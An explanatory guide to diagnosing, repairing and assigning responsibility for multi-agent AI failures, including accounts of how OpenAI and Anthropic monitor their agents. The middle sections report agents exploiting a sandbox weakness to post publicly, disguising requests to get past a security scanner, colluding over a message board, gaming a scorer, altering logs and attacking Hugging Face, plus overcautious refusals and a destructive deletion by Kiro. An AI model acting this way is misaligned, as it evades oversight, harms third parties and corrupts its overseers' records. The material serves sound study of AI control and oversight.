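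Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a definition for cases like this. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. If τ is the actual run, and τ′ is the run that would have followed if agent i had acted correctly at step t, then the mistake is decisive when

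Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the decisive error. Three do here, because the company would have paid only once if the orchestrator had cancelled the first assignment at step 2, if worker 5 had spotted the waiting payment at step 5, or if the checking agent had caught it at step 6. The decisive error is therefore the one at step 2, and the orchestrator is the responsible agent.

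This answer assumes that no new mistake follows the correction. Zhang and colleagues keep the earlier steps as they were and adjust the later ones "to ensure correctness", but real agents might go wrong again. Some failures also have no single decisive error. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough to prevent the failure.

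### How well AI can find the decisive error

A seven-step trace is easy to read, but a long one takes hours, so researchers have tried using AI to find the cause of a failure. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 127 agent teams' failed attempts to answer real-world questions, such as ones that require a web search. An algorithm had assembled 126 of the teams, and people had designed the other, Magentic-One. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 cases. This took them 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per case, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels before discussing them.

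The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the error in three ways. It read the whole trace at once, went through it one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the trace that seemed to contain the error. The table averages the results across both types of team, and across runs where GPT-4o did and did not have the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
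|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole trace at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole trace helped the model identify the agent that caused the failure, but it was worse than guessing at identifying the step where the failure occurred. The best method for finding the step did only slightly better than chance. On the longest traces, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy.

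Results improved in 2026. FALAT, a method by Rafi and colleagues, first works out how the task should have gone, without looking at the agents' steps, because a run can seem consistent when every later step builds on the same mistake. It then marks how the suspicious steps depend on one another, to separate those that introduced an error from those that only passed it on. Finally, it assesses whether correcting each of the three strongest candidates would have produced the right result.

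FALAT found the right step in 46.0 percent of the failures from algorithm-built teams and 29.1 percent of those from Magentic-One. The three basic methods with GPT-4o had found it in at most 26 and 9 percent, respectively. Newer models account for some of the difference, but FALAT also beat CHIEF, an earlier specialised method that found the right step in 37.3 and 17.0 percent of failures with the same models.

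Other studies measure different things, so their scores can't go in the same ranking. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) first asks a model whether the whole trace supports each possible type of error, and then which agent made it. The paper scores this method with F1, as Liu and colleagues did with TrajAD. The best F1 for finding both the agent and the type of error was only about 7.4 percent on Who&When. Checking the type first usually helped the model name the error but sometimes made it worse at naming the agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, F1 for the agent fell from 55.6 to 43.3 percent.

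Scores can be much higher on easier cases. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures with known causes. Researchers made each one by inserting a single error into a successful run, and they kept the run only if it then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". An inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one, and a single-agent run has only one agent that could be at fault.

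For a single important failure, the manager should treat the AI's answer as a suggestion about where to start reading. The answers are more useful when counted across many failures. Zhang and colleagues found that although their three methods were often wrong about individual Magentic-One failures, all three correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. After fifty failures, such a count could show the accounts manager which agent needs attention first.

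### Choosing where to make the repair

The orchestrator made the decisive error. Making it cancel the first assignment before reassigning an invoice prevents only the double payments that start with the orchestrator. Double payments can also happen when a supplier sends the same invoice by email and by post, or when a worker submits a form twice after a connection fails.

The best place to fix this is the payment software, which can reject a second payment with the same supplier and invoice number, even when the first is still waiting to go out. This stops all of these cases without relying on a model to detect the duplicate. She should still correct the orchestrator afterwards, because each double assignment wastes computing and would now send a blocked payment to a person.

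Masad said Replit had similarly begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically, so that an agent working on an app could not reach the live data. That protects the data even if the agent ignores an instruction again.

Some failures are better repaired early. If an orchestrator gives five agents a flawed research plan, a check at the end can only reject the report, because it can't fix the research behind it.

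Zhang and colleagues' definition of the decisive error covers only the agents' actions, so it excludes the payment software and whoever decided that five minutes was long enough to wait for a worker. Finding the decisive error therefore doesn't settle who should bear the loss.

### Testing the repair and restarting

The manager can use the saved traces to test a repair on the case that went wrong. She restores the invoice and the supplier's record to their state before step 2, connects the agents to a copy of the payment software that can't send money, and runs the team again.

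The replay has to reproduce the conditions that caused the fault. If worker 2 answers promptly this time, the orchestrator won't reassign the invoice, and even a useless repair will seem to work. The manager can prevent this by deliberately delaying worker 2's answer. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines separately which reconstructed runs are suitable for later analysis.

She also has to allow for luck, since agents don't act the same way every time. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) mentions a method, DoVer, that accepts a repair if it succeeds in two of three replays. Suppose worker 5 would notice the waiting payment half the time anyway. A change to its instructions that had no effect would then pass this test with a probability of

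3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ = 0.5.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) deals with this by adding placebo replays, which repeat the agent's original action instead of using the proposed correction. In both groups, the same agent continues from that point several times, and only the difference between the groups' results counts as evidence for the correction. The new rule in the payment software needs fewer replays because it works the same way every time, but the manager should check that it doesn't block two genuine invoices for the same amount.

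When the accounts manager restarts the team, she can begin with a small share of the invoices. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic does something similar with Claude Research, keeping the old and new versions running together and gradually moving users across so that an update doesn't disrupt agents in the middle of a task. The accounts manager can't leave the old version sending payments, so her staff have to handle the remaining invoices until she trusts the new one. Her $500 approval limit for the week after a change also applies.

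A week without double payments would tell her little. The fault produced four in about 20,000 invoices, or one in 5,000. Even if the repair had done nothing, the chance of a clean week with 5,000 invoices would be

(1 − 1/5,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.37.

She can learn more by checking the step she repaired. If the orchestrator reassigns ten invoices a day, then in a week at full volume she can check 50 reassignments to see whether it cancelled the first assignment each time.

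## How AI laboratories supervise their own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic face the accounts manager's problems on a much larger scale. Their agents write software for the companies and try to break into computers in security tests. Both companies have described how they supervise these agents and how that supervision failed in 2026. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, but outside researchers investigated the most serious incident.

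### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described an AI monitor for the coding agents its staff use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, calls these agents a particularly sensitive case because they can access some company systems, read the code behind OpenAI's safeguards and sometimes try to change it.

The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time. When an agent finished a session, the monitor read the user's messages, the developer's instructions, the agent's answers, and every tool call and result. It also read the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. It checked for behaviour that didn't match what the user wanted or that broke the company's rules. It gave each suspicious case a category and a severity.

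OpenAI's monitor reads the agent's explanations, which the classifier in Claude Code does not receive. The explanations could mislead the monitor, but they can also help it catch an agent that writes down a plan to break a rule.

The monitor finished within 30 minutes of the end of a session, and serious cases then went to human reviewers, who therefore learned of a problem only after the agent had stopped work. Tarre reports that OpenAI wanted to shorten this delay and eventually check actions before they take effect.

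OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from unusual or local setups. In five months, the monitor read tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. None of the real conversations reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for dangers such as a model carrying out a coherent secret plan.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can investigate properly. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert on no more than about one run in 20,000. Many of those alerts came from staff deliberately provoking the agents, so the rate in ordinary work was lower.

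A rate that low could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses a lot. OpenAI said it couldn't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor missed in real work. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, but employees can report only what they notice. It also got a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI acknowledged that the test was easier in several respects than monitoring real work.

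The alerts were still useful. One agent was refused access to something it needed and tried several ways around the restriction before settling on a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less frequent but didn't stop.

### Asking a model to report its own kind

The monitor was an OpenAI model that read the work of other OpenAI models, sometimes of the same version as itself. Critics asked why it would report another copy of itself if that copy ever planned against the company.

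An OpenAI researcher who works on the monitoring system agreed that the company had to watch for collusion and measure it. But the problem OpenAI saw most often was agents fixating on completing the task, or appearing to complete it, and the researcher thought the most powerful model was the best monitor for now. OpenAI also had several monitors, including older models, read each run.

The older models give some protection, though they probably share part of the newer models' training and some of their blind spots. Critics also asked how the monitor would handle an agent trying to evade it. The researcher answered that an agent would first have to work out how, and that current models tend to reveal such plans in their chain of thought. That answer holds only while models keep writing down what they intend. OpenAI said testing the monitor against deliberate evasion was a high priority.

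A monitor can also be too lenient without colluding. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, to read the records of OpenAI agents that had broken rules. The model often adopted an agent's point of view uncritically, and the researchers worried that its summaries made the agents' reasoning and deception look better than they were. They noticed no case of the model deliberately misleading them, but they couldn't rule it out.

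### From single actions to whole runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave staff limited access to the model, then paused access because it did things that pre-release tests had not revealed.

In one case, the model was working on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but it followed the challenge's instructions to submit them on GitHub. Its sandbox, a closed computing environment, should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but this one found a weakness in the sandbox after an hour and submitted its results publicly.

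OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but this couldn't undo the leak because other participants had already seen the method. Six later record-breaking entries cite it. The leak did little harm in this case.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. After a security scanner blocked the first attempt, the model disguised the next one and told the user in its comments that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The research group's correspondence agent had the same problem, though it disguised nothing. It turned students away through a series of refusals that were each sensible.

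OpenAI made four changes before it restored access:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops and can pause the session.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

This monitor can pause a session while it is running, unlike the March monitor, which read sessions after they had ended. When it pauses one, it alerts the user, who can tell the model to continue if the alarm was false. The user knows the task but also wants it finished, and may get used to clicking "continue".

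To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. In one of these, the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out before it could run, so the low rating seems partly due to luck.

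The replay provides limited evidence of how well the monitor works. OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same bad action, because of chance and imperfections in the reconstructed environment. If the model behaves well in a replay, the result doesn't show whether the monitor would have caught it misbehaving. OpenAI also used the observed failures to build its tests and improve the model, so the replay shows how the system handles problems OpenAI already knew about. It can't show how often the monitor would catch a new problem, and OpenAI published no detection rate.

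OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. That is encouraging, but this result also depends on the safeguards detecting any circumvention.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

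The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found they could leave messages through an internal service they all used to install software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

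About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The trouble started with tasks that the agents couldn't complete. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But in their reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers they had obtained improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had no such check. The agents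 attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

The agents also formed a team that nobody had set up. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, though they didn't always succeed.

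The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, according to the investigators' reading of their reasoning. They joined because it might help the others cheat. Once the attack was under way, more than 90 percent of the agents active on the message board took part.

### When people noticed

People at OpenAI first saw signs of the problem in May, about eight weeks before the company blocked the test. The table follows OpenAI's technical report.

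| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Used a message board and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Explored OpenAI's research network during an ExploitGym test | A security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
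| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared software service until it failed | Staff found that someone had gained administrator control of the service and took it offline |
| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted its security tests |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
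| 19 July | Broke into some of OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised another alarm |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and blocked ExploitGym |

OpenAI made the connection partly by accident. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because its attacker had taken them.

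Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by then the agents could also read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that was supposed to detect intruders.

On 27 June, the alarm went off and staff correctly traced it to the test, but they let the test continue, so a better detector would not have solved the problem. Unauthorised hacking may have looked like part of the exercise, because the test asked agents to hack. In early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents also didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI. The company accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

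The 99.9 percent coverage from March was of little help either, because it referred to coding agents. OpenAI says its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on coding, but the attack came from research work. A manager who is given a coverage figure should ask which agents it leaves out.

### OpenAI's new rules for alarms

OpenAI now aims to monitor every kind of work in which a model can use tools. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building software to stop a test when nobody answers.

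Under the new rules, staff need a reason to let a test continue, rather than a reason to stop it as in June. This will interrupt more harmless work, but losing an hour of research does much less harm than an attack on another company.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a similar change after an attack that ran from a Saturday to a Monday. A serious signal now reaches a responder at the company within minutes, on any day of the week.

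OpenAI claims its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also ran the review system from Codex, its coding product, on some of the agents' records and found the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. These results are plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran these checks, and a page sent on 10 July would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

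### What the investigators could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The three spent six days at OpenAI and read, mostly with the help of AI, about 1,300 agent records and the contents of the main message board. Their findings on how many agents took part, what the agents did and why are the best independent evidence about the incident.

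They didn't investigate how OpenAI detected the attack, how well its safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the dates on which its staff noticed something and for the claim about the new monitor.

OpenAI also chose the period the investigators examined, supplied the data and could remove anything that wasn't public. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about drafting and removals, but they stand by their conclusions.

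The investigators also couldn't fully rely on the records, because agents had experimented with altering them. In at least 96, or about 7 percent, part of the record no longer matched what the agent had done. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Where agents explained their interest in altering records, they said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. More careful alterations would have been harder to find, so Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that they missed some.

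OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the 7 percent, because the investigators got their records from OpenAI. Both could be true if the monitors read a separate copy that the agents couldn't reach, so anyone who relies on a monitor needs to know which copy it reads.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which sometimes managed further agents. The agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human could have read everything in six days.

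### How Anthropic monitors its agents

Anthropic's supervision had a similar gap. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. An outside partner's test environment had internet access by mistake, although the models had been told that they had none. A few days later, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions.

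Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why the company didn't notice sooner. It already monitored its internal coding agents after the fact, and it kept the most autonomous ones in sandboxes or had a classifier check their actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode. But it had focused less on tests, especially those run by partners. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it ran automated reviews of a sample of the records afterwards. Like the accounts manager's random audit, such a sample can reveal a recurring fault but may easily miss a single serious breach.

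The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its systems would ever have caught the incidents by themselves. Anthropic confirms that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, which supports the criticism.

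Anthropic says in a follow-up assessment that its pre-release tests also did not reveal misalignment this severe, meaning behaviour so far from what the company intended. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a security task with no permitted solution.

### What Anthropic changed in August

Anthropic paused its security tests and built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is stricter than Claude Code's auto mode, where an agent can continue after an action is blocked.

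Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models. It is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. Anthropic reports all of these changes itself and gives no figures for how often the new classifier misses an escape or stops harmless work. It plans to have METR independently review the incidents.

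It also asked its outside testers to adopt new practices, two of which would suit almost any manager of agents. Testers should confirm that a task is possible before they assign it, because agents with an impossible task often look for another way to finish. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement of fact is false, and a model that has been told it may conclude that the systems it can reach aren't real.

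### When people are the bottleneck

At both companies, a person makes the final decision on an alarm, and both have had trouble with this step. In early 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged tasks that a model could pass by cheating, but a person had to rule on each one, and staff could not repair or remove faulty tasks quickly enough to keep up. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of them and reinstated each flagged task only after fixing it.

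The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the work was twice as fast as it would be without AI.

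Such estimates are hard to check from outside. For a risk report in February, Anthropic surveyed its staff about how much AI was speeding up research. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options, and asked Anthropic to publish other kinds of evidence. METR's own research had shown that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

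Hiring more reviewers would relieve the bottleneck only if they judged the alarms correctly. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags on faulty training tasks as false alarms, so models kept training on those tasks for longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

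## Who is responsible for what agents do

The orchestrator made the decisive error behind the double payment, but it can't explain the error to the company's auditors or repay the money, so a person has to give the explanation and some company has to bear any remaining loss.

Being accountable for a task means having to answer for the result by explaining what happened, fixing any problem and telling whoever needs to know. Being legally liable means having to pay compensation or face another legal penalty. For example, when a courier's driver drops a parcel, the driver did the task, a depot manager has to explain the damage to the customer, and the courier company usually pays for it.

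Tomašev and colleagues point out that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as work, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. An employee who is given authority can also take on some of the accountability. An agent can be given authority, such as permission to prepare payments, but it can't lose its job or be sued. People therefore remain accountable, and an organisation should decide which people before the first serious mistake.

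### Assigning the roles

Four parties usually matter. One person may fill two of these roles, as the accounts manager does.

| Party | What it does | What it is accountable for | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who delegates | Chooses the task and writes the instructions | Whether the task was suitable and the instructions complete | Usually the employer's |
| Accountable owner | Sets the limits, reviews results and stops the agents | The overall result, including repairs and reports | Usually the employer's |
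| Team that built the agent | Designs, tests and updates it | Whether it works as designed, and whether changes are safe | Usually the employer's, if the team is in-house |
| Supplier | Provides the model or other software | Whatever it promised | To the customer under the contract, and sometimes to people who suffer harm |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how PwC Singapore divides these duties for a system of three agents that drafts sections of internal reports. A use case owner confirms there is a good business reason for the system and remains accountable for its responsible use. A technology risk team advises on controls. PwC's AI Factory, which built the system, watches for changes in the underlying model and manages updates, so users don't have to. Specialists check and approve each draft before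 anyone relies on it.

This division is sensible, but drafting is an easy case because a specialist sees every draft before it has any effect. Most of the invoice team's payments go out before anyone sees them.

A company has to set out its suppliers' duties in a contract. IMDA recommends that companies agree clear terms on security, performance and data protection, and ask suppliers for features such as a log of tool calls. If the supplier won't provide these, the company can give the agent less access or build its own.

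IMDA also recommends giving each agent a unique identity and tying it to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Of these, only a human user is a person who can answer questions. If the company ties worker 5 to the orchestrator, it still needs to name someone who answers for the orchestrator. Naming only "the finance department" is too vague to be much help when a problem comes up outside office hours.

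### Who answers for the double payment

Suppose the company's automation team built the invoice agents, using a model from an AI laboratory and payment software from a vendor. The responsibilities might then look like this:

| Party | Part in the double payment | What it has to do now |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts manager | Delegated the work and is the accountable owner. Her record told agents to stop if an invoice might be a duplicate. | Recover the money, report the error and decide when to restart |
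| Automation team | Let the orchestrator reassign an invoice after five minutes without cancelling the first assignment | Repair the orchestrator and explain why testing missed the fault |
| Payment software vendor | Sold software that looks for duplicates only among confirmed payments | Change the check, or show that it had told customers about the limit |
| Model supplier | Provided the model that overlooked a waiting payment | Probably nothing, unless it had promised that such errors would not happen |
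| The company | Employs the manager and the automation team | Bear any loss that nobody repays |

The supplier that received $2,400 too much will usually have to return it, since people can generally recover money they paid by mistake. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the company could claim against the software vendor, but only if the vendor promised a complete duplicate check in the contract. If the manual explained the check's limit, the automation team should have read it.

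The accounts manager shouldn't take the blame for failing to notice sooner. She reviews 20 of the 940 smaller payments each day, so the chance that her audit would include any of the month's four second payments was only

1 − (1 − 20/940)⁴ ≈ 0.08.

She was lucky to find one. It is fairer to ask her whether anyone had checked that the payment software enforced her rule about duplicates. She wrote the rule, so she could have asked the automation team to test it with a fake invoice before the agents started.

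### When nobody owns the agent

Many organisations haven't assigned these roles. In 2025 the software company Asana surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in the United States and Britain, and a third didn't know whom to contact about a problem with AI. Wharton's 2025 report on AI adoption found that a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI, such as a chief AI officer. Both figures come from ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*.

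The two figures measure different things, though ITPro treats the second as support for the first. A company without a chief AI officer can still name an owner for every agent, which would serve its employees better than having an officer most of them have never heard of. Neither figure shows how many agents lack an owner. Asana sells software for assigning work, so it benefits when companies worry about unclear roles.

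Newer evidence is indirect. In Microsoft's 2026 survey, only a minority of AI users said their team had documented how its agents work and hand over to people. Teams that haven't documented when an agent hands over work probably haven't recorded who takes it over.

Having an owner also helps little without good traces. Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire told ITPro that a company must be able to reconstruct a workflow to defend it.

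### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, blame may fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the system and the company behind it.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. They made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice flying by hand at that height, and they had to take over when the speed readings were unreliable.

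The same can happen to someone who approves an agent's work. Suppose the finance director reacts to the double payments by requiring the accounts manager to approve all 1,000 invoices a day. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, she would have about 29 seconds for each. The rule would make the finance director look careful, but it wouldn't make the agents more reliable. Because the accounts manager's name would be on every payment, the records would show after the next mistake that she had checked the payment and missed the error.

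### Is a human always accountable?

Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) write in *Your AI agent can be a teammate* that "human accountability for the outcome remains constant" whether people treat an agent as a tool, an intern or an expert. Many companies follow a similar rule. This helps because without a named person, everyone can wait for someone else to act.

The rule can reasonably require that somebody always explain and repair an agent's mistakes, but it is unfair to blame that person automatically. Blame should depend on whether she had the time to check the agent's work, the information to spot a problem and the power to stop the agent. The table applies this test to four ways of organising the accounts manager's job.

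| Arrangement | Time | Information | Power to stop | What she can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She approves the 40 largest invoices a day | 4 minutes each | The payment form and original documents | She can refuse | Each approval |
| She approves all 1,000 | 29 seconds each | The same documents, with no time to read them | She can refuse | Very little, unless she chose this arrangement |
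| She reviews 20 smaller payments a day | 4 minutes each | Nothing about the other 920 | She can block later payments | The limits and the audit, but not every payment |
| She reads a weekly summary, and IT controls the agents | Plenty | Only what the orchestrator includes | She has to ask IT | Acting on what the summary contains |

If the owner fails the test, accountability should move to whoever set the workload, withheld the information or kept control of the stop button. In the second row, that is the finance director. But an owner who knows she can't do the job has a duty to say so, preferably in writing and before anything goes wrong.

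The test becomes harder to pass as people move further from individual decisions. Masters and colleagues want a manager agent to run the work from moment to moment while a person controls the objectives and keeps general oversight. That person can fairly answer for the objectives, the choice of manager agent and the limits on it, but not for one bad assignment among thousands.

In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute in Germany, warns that too many people see human oversight as a cure-all. He says reviewers don't always judge an AI's decisions well, partly because they often can't see how the AI reached them.

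IMDA suggests checking for this by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action and how long they take. A low rejection rate is as hard to interpret as a low intervention rate. An employer could also misuse these figures. If the accounts manager takes 29 seconds per invoice because she has 1,000 to review, her response time is evidence of her workload, and using it against her would create another moral crumple zone.

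### Was the Amazon outage a user's error?

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers let the agent make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

Amazon disputed this account of the cause. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that the interruption affected only the service customers use to track their spending, and only in one region.

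Both descriptions can be true, since the agent may have chosen a destructive action that its permissions allowed. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but most engineers would hesitate to delete something customers were using. Amazon's comparison with other tools leaves out the agent's choice of action, which an ordinary tool would not have made.

"User error" also doesn't identify which person was at fault. If the engineer bypassed a control or approved the deletion after reading the request, much of the responsibility is his. If he had permissions he didn't know about, more of it belongs to whoever managed access. A trace with the instructions, permissions and approvals could show which of these happened.

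Amazon built the agent, used it and employed the engineer, so the company was responsible whichever description is right. The description still matters to Amazon because it sells Kiro to other companies, and in a case involving an outside customer, the description could decide who pays. Amazon said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which suggests it saw a weakness in its own procedures as well as one person's mistake.

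### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known legal ruling in this area concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He bought two flights for C$1,630.36 in total, but Air Canada refused the refund because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

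In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its information was wrong or misleading, that it had been careless, that he reasonably relied on the information, and that this cost him money. The tribunal found that he had proved all five and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, which included $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

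Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" that "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. People often attribute the separate-entity claim to Air Canada, but it was the tribunal's reading of the airline's argument. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what the chatbot told customers because the chatbot was part of its website.

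The chatbot had linked to another page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. That reasoning would count against a company that relies on a disclaimer telling customers to verify what its agent tells them, though the result would depend on the wording and circumstances.

The ruling has limits as a guide to AI agents. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose decisions don't bind courts. Air Canada presented little evidence and didn't provide the contract terms it relied on. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care. It didn't hold that a company is liable for every mistake its chatbot makes, so a company with records of careful testing might have a better defence. The lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental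 step from earlier law on automated tools with fixed programs.

### California's AB 316

A California law, AB 316, bars companies in civil cases from arguing that they aren't to blame because an AI system caused the harm by its own choice. According to Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the law covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. The governor signed it in October 2025, and it has been part of the state's Civil Code, as section 1714.46, since January 2026.

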